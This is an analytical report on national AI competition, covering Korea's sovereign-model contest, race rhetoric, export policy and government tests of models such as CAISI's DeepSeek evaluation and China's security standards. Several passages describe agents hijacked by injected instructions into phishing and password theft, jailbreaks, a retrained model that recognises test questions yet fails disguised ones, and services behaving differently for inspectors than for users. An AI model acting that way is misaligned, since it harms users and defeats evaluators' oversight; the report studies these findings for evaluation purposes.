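In June 2025 South Korea launched a contest to develop language models that the country could run without depending on foreign companies. It aimed for at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August the science ministry chose five groups of companies, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) put their combined support at 200 billion won.

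*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the design as a tournament in which the government eliminates a team about every six months and shifts its resources to the survivors. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from Naver and SK Telecom and gave them to the other three teams. 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* that by the third round each team was due to receive about 1,000 chips, which would cost some 40 billion won (about $30 million) to rent for six months. Motif Technologies, a start-up that joined the contest later, had raised only $17 million from investors in total.

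The ministry awards 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert review and 25 for user tests. In the first round, the benchmarks included both common tests and tests proposed by the teams. LG got 33.6 of the 40 benchmark points and won with 90.2 overall, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). A few weeks earlier, The Korea Times (2025) had put LG's model at 104 percent of the benchmark performance of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. By that comparison, LG had already passed the 95 percent target, but both rivals were open-weight models and neither was its developer's best. Money Today (2026) reported that by August 2026 the ministry was considering a major redesign of the contest because Korean models were still far behind the frontier.

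In the second round, 25 of the 40 benchmark points came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an American testing firm, and 15 from a benchmark run by a Korean government agency. According to *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (서, 2026), the index combines nine tests, ranging from office work and banking to physics. Motif came first on the index by ten points, and LG, which had won the first round, came last of the four remaining teams. The ministry eliminated Motif five days after these results appeared.

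### How the scoring rule decided who lost

Motif filed an objection, complaining that the ministry's formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four points (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry then published the full scores, which an adjunct professor at Gachon University sets out in the column *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이, 2026).

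If an index scored out of 100 counts for 25 points, a 16-point gap shrinks to four points. Another common rule gives the best entrant full marks and scales the others in proportion to it. The table shows how that rule would have changed the totals.

| Team | Score on the index | Published total | Total if the best index score earned all 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 | 80.5 |
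| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 | 80.3 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Motif | 47 | 65.8 | 78.9 |

Under the second rule, LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif. The same would have happened under the ministry's rule if the index had counted for about 38 points instead of 25 and the other parts had shrunk in proportion. The choice of rule decided which company kept its chips, even though the models would have performed the same under any of them.

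Motif lost its lead because it came last in both expert review and user testing, 2.4 and 5 points behind the best team. Kan and colleagues call the result baffling. They write that the users knew whose model they were testing, and that the ten experts graded matters such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", which favour large companies. 이 replies that the index tests only English text, and that Motif also came last on the Korean agency's benchmark. He adds that users notice faults that benchmarks miss, such as a model's failure to recover from an error.

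He is right that a model for Korean ministries and factories should work well in Korean. But a company's future plans are not a property of its model, and 이 himself concedes that written reviews by ten people are a weak basis for 35 points. The ministry had settled the criteria with the teams beforehand. In Kim (2026), *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination*, the vice minister says the ministry kept discussing the scoring until the companies' objections were resolved.

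### What the Korean teams did

Between the two rounds, SK Telecom enlarged its model from 519 billion to 688 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* that LG's co-director called a much larger model an unavoidable strategic choice for competing with the frontier. Yet Motif beat both companies on the index with 314 billion parameters. After the second round, Upstage said it would improve its model through use on Daum, a Korean web portal, and SK Telecom promised results that the whole Korean industry could use. These are only plans, but they are consistent with the scoring, in which the ministry had raised the weight of usability in expert review from 10 to 15 points and user testing counted for another 25.

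Motif had bought a dataset related to the Artificial Analysis index. It said it had done no special training to raise its score, and Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorization or overfitting. That makes copied answers unlikely, but how much of Motif's work went into tasks resembling those in the index remains unknown. 이 thinks the incentive matters more than one company's intentions. If the index alone determined the winner, he argues, every team would train for it, and South Korea would be spending public money to climb a San Francisco company's leaderboard. He recommends in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, using such an index only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 percent of the score. Other experts quoted in the article want more benchmarks and clearer targets for usability.

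Artificial Analysis, which owns the index, can also change it between rounds. It revised the index in September. In 장 (2026), *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관*, the company's co-founder George Cameron said that the revision had nothing to do with Motif's elimination. Regular changes make the index harder to train for, but they also mean the ministry cannot promise its teams a fixed test.

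The contest continues, with two finalists due in February 2027, but the gap with foreign models has helped lead the government to plan a separate frontier programme from March. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) puts the programme's budget at 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), about ten times what Kan and colleagues give for the whole contest. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon also cited cybersecurity threats as a reason for the programme. Choi Kyoung-jin, a researcher at Gachon University, warned that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". A target set as a share of a rival's performance rises whenever the rival releases a better model.

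Germany also pays for national competitiveness in AI, but it first used a jury to decide which teams to fund. SPRIND (2026), the German agency for breakthrough innovation, chose ten European teams for a €125 million challenge to build labs that can compete with the United States and China. Each team can receive up to €26.5 million, though the budget can't cover that much for all ten. The jury of researchers and founders can reward an unusual approach that has no scores yet, but its judgment is harder for outsiders to check than a score.

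### National rankings and other measures of success

A good rank is useful publicity for companies and governments. In July 2026 Motif announced that an early version of its model had scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest outside the United States and China and equal to DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It also claimed to be only three to five months behind the leading models, as 서 (2026) reports in *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입*. In the spring, CAISI had put V4 Pro eight months behind. When a reporter asked whether the contest's real goal was to pick one or two national champions, the vice minister noted that seven of the 58 companies on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were South Korean. A company with a weak model adds as much to that count as one with a strong model.

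National AI indices combine such figures with others, including measures of research, investment, skills and infrastructure. The weights can matter more than the data. Suppose an index scores countries on the quality of their best model and on how widely their people and businesses use AI. Three invented countries have the scores below.

| Country | Best model | Use of AI | Total, weights 60 and 40 percent | Total, weights 40 and 60 percent |
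|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 74 (1st) | 66 (3rd) |
| B | 75 | 70 | 73 (2nd) | 72 (2nd) |
| C | 60 | 85 | 70 (3rd) | 75 (1st) |

Moving 20 percentage points of weight from models to use reverses the order. A company that sells AI services can use either ranking to support its advice. In an economic blueprint for South Korea, OpenAI cites the country's high standing in AI readiness. It recommends that South Korea build its own models but also work with frontier developers, which include OpenAI.

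In August 2025 China's State Council set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, as part of "AI Plus", its plan for spreading AI through the economy. On this measure, a cheap model used in many factories counts for more than a more capable one that few can afford. Within weeks of DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025, more than 20 large state-owned companies, including the oil company Sinopec, had begun integrating it into their operations, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. These companies acted before the targets were set, and DeepSeek's sudden fame probably helped. Adoption figures are also easy to inflate, since a company can install a model that its staff rarely use.

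Some American companies also want to judge national success by how widely AI is used. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that America's leadership would depend on a strong open ecosystem rather than on "one frontier AI model". Kan and colleagues point out that Nvidia needs such an ecosystem because OpenAI and Anthropic are on course to dominate demand for its chips. At the time, the best American open models, including one from Nvidia, scored lower on the Artificial Analysis index than Motif's.

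### How the gap enters lobbying and export policy

In March 2025, American companies sent the White House their advice for a national AI plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's claim that policy decisions would determine the outcome of global competition. In its submission, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was small and shrinking. It also asked for relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material, both of which would have helped the company regardless of what DeepSeek did.

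Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but the ban did not become law. The shrinking gap may have strengthened the case for deregulation, but it did not start the policy. President Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal his predecessor's AI order, and he had already ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to American AI leadership on 23 January 2025, only three days after DeepSeek released R1.

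Others drew the opposite conclusion from a small gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that the United States should therefore tighten its chip export controls. The Center for a New American Security put Chinese models three to 12 months behind. It recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and that allies act together, according to Huxiu. Abiri writes that the gap fell from nine to two percent in 13 months and concludes that weakening safety rules to gain speed is pointless, because rivals soon catch up. His percentages match Stanford HAI's comparison of Chatbot Arena ratings. Those ratings have an arbitrary zero, so percentage differences between them are poor evidence of how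 quickly capabilities spread.

The gap alone doesn't justify any of these policies. A seven-month lag supports export controls only if chips are what holds Chinese developers back, and it supports deregulation only if safety rules slow American labs by a comparable amount. The lobbying documents are strong evidence of how companies used the gap, but they do little to show that it changed the companies' own plans.

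Export controls did affect what engineers in China worked on. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) describes training on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication software to make better use of those connections. But a narrow gap in benchmark scores cannot have caused the controls, because the United States had introduced broad chip controls in October 2022, before DeepSeek existed as a company.

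### Safety staff, computing power and release dates

Labs rarely publish how many people or chips they assign to safety, so most of the evidence comes from promises, leaks and former employees. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received it. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he resigned that month that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

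The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check new models for dangers, down from months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. Testers could miss more dangers in less time, but better tools could also make testing faster. In the same month, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first check that this would not significantly increase the overall risk, and to disclose the decision publicly. The change makes a rival's behaviour an official reason to lower a safeguard, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI has lowered one for that reason.

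These cases show pressure on resources at one company, and that pressure could have come from American rivals. None of them measures how much national competition harms safety.

### Telling national from commercial rivalry

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would have reasons to release models quickly and publish flattering scores even if China had no AI industry. In the Financial Times report, the pressure to hurry came from American rivals such as Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's safety team ran short of computing power before DeepSeek became famous. In 2023, Anthropic was telling investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", a pitch quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025). The pitch promised a lasting lead for a company, and arguments about China later made the same promise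 for a country.

National competition should produce some behaviour that customers would not pay for. In South Korea, according to Kan and colleagues, the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud in the first round of its contest because the company's model used image and sound components from Alibaba's Qwen models. A business that buys a chatbot has little reason to care whether the developer trained those components itself, and using free ones saves money. The contest rewarded building everything domestically. Naver said it could replace the components but chose not to re-enter, so it clearly lost public support because of the rule. It is less clear whether the rule also changed how Naver builds its commercial products.

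Motif's elimination shows another difference between the two pressures. A top score on a global index attracts customers and investors, but Motif had one and still lost its government support. Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to leave the country to find money and chips, which would defeat the purpose of a national programme.

The American government has been willing to slow the country's own leading labs. It temporarily stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 and contributed to delays of OpenAI models in 2026. To test whether national competition affects the labs' own decisions, researchers could compare how a lab reacts to Chinese and American releases with similar scores. If it shortens testing or brings forward a launch equally after both, commercial rivalry is enough to explain the reaction. A stronger reaction to the Chinese release, even when that model takes few customers, would point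 to national competition.

### The dispute over whether there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, called the idea of a US-China race to superintelligence "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. He argues that American companies and officials have promoted it with little evidence that China is pursuing the same goal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They quote a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a Manhattan Project-like programme to build artificial general intelligence, and they fear that such plans, which assume a race, could provoke one.

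China's adoption targets fit this view, since a government that expected superintelligence to decide the competition would probably put less emphasis on AI in factories. But the United States is not alone in pursuing frontier AI. Alibaba's chief executive has called artificial general intelligence the company's primary objective (Amadori et al.). South Korea's science minister wrote that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could become far wider. He was defending his own programme, but South Korea is spending substantial sums on that belief. There is good evidence that several countries are competing over AI, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese state is racing towards superintelligence.

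The security argument for keeping the lead in AI does not depend on China racing today. As Amadori and colleagues describe it, AI systems will at some point do most AI research themselves. Progress will then speed up, and the country ahead will use its better systems to move further ahead. It could then build weapons and defences that its rivals cannot match. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that in such a period "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that a lasting advantage of this kind is plausible at some point.

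Abiri answers that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last. The two sides are partly talking about different periods, because a lead that disappears within months today could last once AI does the research. As progress accelerates, the same lag in months also means a wider gap in capability. But even a growing lead might not bring military dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligent AI.

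They also dispute the assumption behind the whole security argument, that the winner will control what it builds. If a lab cuts its safety work to stay seven months ahead and then loses control of its system, the lead does not help its country. The lead would be valuable if the lab spent those months on safety, as some supporters of an American lead recommend. But that requires a government or company to slow down while a rival is catching up, which earns no credit in a ranking based only on capability.

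## How governments write national aims into tests of AI models

Governments also test AI models for qualities other than capability, such as safety, security and neutrality, but they disagree about what these words mean. American testers call a model secure if attackers cannot easily turn it against its user. Chinese regulators use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and they apply it to political content as well as to fraud and violence. In the United States, the official definition of an unbiased model changed when the president changed. Once a government puts its definition into a test, developers have a reason to train their models to meet it.

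### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The US testing unit has changed its name along with the government's aims. It began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

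President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence". On 30 September NIST published the first results. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

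The largest differences were in security. In one set of tests, attackers tried to hijack models working as agents by giving them malicious instructions. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, was on average 12 times more likely to obey than the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 then answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

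CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek's list prices were low, but CAISI counted the total cost of completing a task, including retries, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

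### How CAISI measured party narratives

CAISI tested the models for political influence with 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Each model's score is the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agree with. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, while the American models scored 2 to 3 percent.

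CAISI's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. V3.1 echoed only about twice as many in English, but four to six times as many in Chinese. These ratios compare small percentages, so V3.1 avoided most of the narratives in both languages.

In December 2025 CAISI published a similar test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so these figures can't be compared directly with V3.1's. On the expanded test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about as high as Kimi in Chinese.

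CAISI labelled higher scores as "more censored", which confuses censorship with repeating talking points. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre censors the subject completely, but it could get a low score because it repeats no talking points. Fact-checking can settle whether a talking point about an event is false, but it cannot settle an opinion about who should govern a territory.

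Some of the difference between languages probably comes from the text that all developers train their models on. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Testers therefore need to compare Chinese and American models in the same language before attributing a high score to Chinese government policy.

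### Whether the DeepSeek report was political

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford calls CAISI's evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes uncensored AI models and strongly supports open ones, so he also has an interest in the dispute. He raises several objections of varying quality to the method.

He is right that outsiders cannot rerun CAISI's private benchmarks. But CAISI did include another open model, gpt-oss, despite his claim that it left them out. Adding Meta's Llama or the French company Mistral's models would have helped to show whether DeepSeek's weaknesses were typical of open models. CAISI also explained why it chose the smaller American model for its cost comparison and acknowledged the comparison's limits, although he writes that it gave no method.

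His most serious objection is that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. An American model might repeat Washington's account of a war or a surveillance programme as readily as DeepSeek repeats Beijing's. CAISI asked only about China, so it could detect the Chinese government's influence but could not compare it with the American government's.

Lutnick said in the press release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's scores support the first statement only in some fields.

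| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 77.6 |

V3.1 was far behind in hacking, but it nearly matched both American models in general knowledge and beat Claude Opus 4 in mathematics. Lutnick exaggerates these results, but that doesn't make them wrong. The hijacking result would still matter to a bank building an agent on DeepSeek's model. Hartford also exaggerates when he says the evaluation implied espionage. The press release warns about hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship, but it does not allege that DeepSeek's models contain hidden spying software.

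CAISI's later work is evidence against the charge that it always finds what the government wants. It found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's July report on a Chinese model, had mixed results. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but tailored attacks succeeded against it sooner than against the closed American models. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

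That comparison depends on how people use the models. CAISI ran the American models with their developers' safety filters on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, as a company hosting the model itself would. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's own service might perform differently.

Neither the V4 Pro report nor the GLM-5.2 report included a score for party narratives, so a customer cannot use the series to tell whether newer Chinese models repeat more or fewer of these narratives. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported in October 2026 that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the unit, and that three of its senior staff would now report to them. This gives political officials more say over what the unit tests, though it does not show that anyone has altered a score.

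### The order against "woke AI"

The US government also sets political requirements for the American models it buys. Under President Joe Biden, officials concerned about AI bias focused on unlawful discrimination, especially in the government's own use of AI. Brookings, an American think tank, says Trump takes the opposite view, treating Biden's equity efforts as the bias to remove.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids them to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). As an example, the order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and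 the American Founding Fathers in images.

That example describes a real error, and a model that made it would fail a fair test of historical accuracy. But the order names the dogma of only one political side. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The order still leaves companies a lot of discretion. It forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgments into their models, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A company can comply by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. If an agency ends a contract because a company broke these rules and failed to fix the problem, the company must pay for removing its model.

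The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask every supplier for a usage policy, a description of the model, materials for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask the supplier to disclose the results of its own bias tests, for instance on pairs of political prompts, and any changes it made to comply with foreign regulations. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions for applying the guidance.

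The guidance has no standard test and no pass mark. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, notes that the guidance does not ban any particular model. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that suppliers evaluate themselves and that agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Her example is Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that includes her organization had complained that Grok promoted claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned the Holocaust death toll, but the government continued to expand its use. If agencies enforce a neutrality rule against only some suppliers, a company learns more from how the rule is enforced than from its text.

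The General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, may introduce stricter tests. In March 2026 it proposed contract terms that would let officials test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", FedScoop reported. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the draft gave no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure.

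GSA revised the draft in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the revision dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but would require suppliers to "ensure" neutrality, whereas the March version required only commercial efforts. GSA could test a model at any time with its own benchmarks, and would have to reveal them only if it used the results against the supplier. The published text was a draft for comment (GSA, 2026), so it did not yet bind anyone. CAISI has also agreed to help GSA evaluate models for federal buyers (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*).

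### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

Within four months of the order, two of the largest American developers published political bias tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published on 9 October, describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, in five versions that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that OpenAI took the topics from US party platforms and cultural debates.

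An AI model grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming the user's language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found about 30 percent less bias in its GPT-5 models than in GPT-4o and o3. Strongly liberal prompts still produced more bias than strongly conservative ones, but The Decoder reported that the difference appeared smaller in GPT-5.

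OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. The figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because most people use ChatGPT for other things, such as recipes or code, where political bias has little chance to appear.

Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* in November 2025. Its main test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair requests the same kind of help for opposite sides, which might mean one essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and another in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model being tested refused.

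| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers with opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96 percent | 34 percent | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 percent | 46 percent | 5 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 percent | 28 percent | 3 percent |
| Llama 4 | 66 percent | 31 percent | 9 percent |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on even-handedness, at 97 percent, and GPT-5 scored 89 percent. The ranking depends on the measure, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far more even-handed than Llama 4 but mentioned opposing views slightly less often.

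One of the models being compared was also the grader, so Anthropic repeated part of the test on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader, as described in its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. The two graders' ratings differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The ratings therefore differed partly because the graders applied different standards of even-handedness, which more prompts would not have resolved.

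OpenAI and Anthropic also define balance differently. Two equally passionate essays, one for each party, would pass as even-handed on Anthropic's test. On OpenAI's test, each essay could lose marks for one-sidedness or inflamed language, depending on what the user had requested. Neither test mainly checks whether the answers are true. When the evidence clearly favours one side of a factual dispute, two equally persuasive essays may pass a test of even-handedness even though one of them misleads the reader. The executive order requires both truth and neutrality but does not specify which takes priority when they conflict.

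Anthropic's test is closely tied to its training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. Anthropic says it began developing these traits in early 2024, well before the order, and OpenAI said its test took months of work. The order gave both companies another reason to publish their results, since federal buyers can now ask for them, but the timing alone does not show that the order changed how either company trained its models.

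### China's security requirements

Chinese law gives political tests much more force. A company that offers the public a generative AI service must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. Rules in force since August 2023 also require such services to uphold "core socialist values".

In February 2024, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards turned these rules into numerical tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept the same general approach. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Some are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the country's image. Others, such as discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable medical information, would also appear in a Western safety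 policy.

The company has to write its own questions and keep them up to date. The document sets minimum sizes and results for three tests.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
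| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5 percent refused |

The third test prevents a company from passing with a model that avoids politics altogether. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects. A model therefore has to identify which political questions it may answer and answer them acceptably.

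The thresholds also give companies a reason to do better than the stated minimum. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of forbidden questions on average. To pass on a random sample of 300, it must refuse at least 285, and it would fail by chance more than 40 percent of the time. A model that refuses 97 percent would pass about 98 percent of the time. A company that wants to be confident of passing will therefore train for a higher refusal rate, and it will need a similar margin on the questions that the model should answer.

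Companies must sample each source of training data before using it and reject the source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. Reviewers must also check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96 percent of those must be acceptable. Companies also need a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords for filtering. Chat services such as DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi also block some questions and answers with filters outside the model.

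Officials also run their own tests. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model had failed the first time. The company got no clear reason, so its staff spent months asking other developers for advice and making adjustments. The newspaper also reported that some companies blocked all questions about President Xi Jinping after releasing their models to the public, since the limit on refusals applied to the test. A model can therefore behave differently for inspectors and customers without any change in its training.

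### Effects on what models write

Huawei's retraining of DeepSeek's R1 is one of the clearest examples of training for these aims. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the Chinese technology company had worked with Zhejiang University to make the model avoid politically sensitive and harmful content. Huawei said the new version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, was nearly 100 percent successful in ordinary tests but only 40 percent successful when users disguised their requests, for instance as role-play. The model had evidently learned to recognize typical test questions much better than the subjects behind them. Huawei also said general performance fell by less than 1 percent, so a normal capability benchmark would barely have shown the change.

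Training for political acceptability can also affect answers about countries other than China. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, asked models about human rights, opposition groups and ethnic minorities around the world. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese Communist Party messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, regardless of which country the question was about. Sometimes they gave China's official position instead of discussing that country. On the ten topics where party framing was most common, its share was 24 percent in English and 59 percent in Mandarin.

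UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* cites an Estonian study in which researchers asked DeepSeek about the killing of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine. DeepSeek gave a vague answer and added, without being asked about China, that China had always supported peace and dialogue.

These studies measure what the models write, and they can't fully separate the effects of the security tests from those of Chinese training data or a company's own caution. Companies' preparation for tests in Chinese could explain the language difference, but so could Chinese-language training data. A stronger study would compare the same model before and after its developer prepared it for registration. Huawei's project comes close, although the company did the measuring itself.

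The effects can spread when other companies build on Chinese models. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that traces of state guidance persist in such products. In the first half of 2025, 39 percent of the adapted models that developers shared on Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models, were based on Alibaba's Qwen models. A Chinese political test may therefore partly shape a chatbot sold by a European company, even though that chatbot never had to take the test.

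### When a value-laden test is still a sound measurement

A measurement can serve a political aim and still be reliable. Legislators make a political choice when they set the legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood, but a breathalyser can measure the alcohol accurately. A test of an AI model can also be reliable if its designers define what they are measuring, let others examine the questions and apply the same test to every model.

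The definition matters most, because without one nobody can judge a test's construct validity. CAISI defined its narrative score clearly enough, as agreement with party talking points, but then labelled it censorship. China's list of 31 risks is fairly specific, though an official still has to decide what harms the country's image. The American purchasing guidance is the weakest here, because it requires neutrality without saying how to measure it. Two suppliers could both report passing a bias test when one had measured tone and the other equal treatment.

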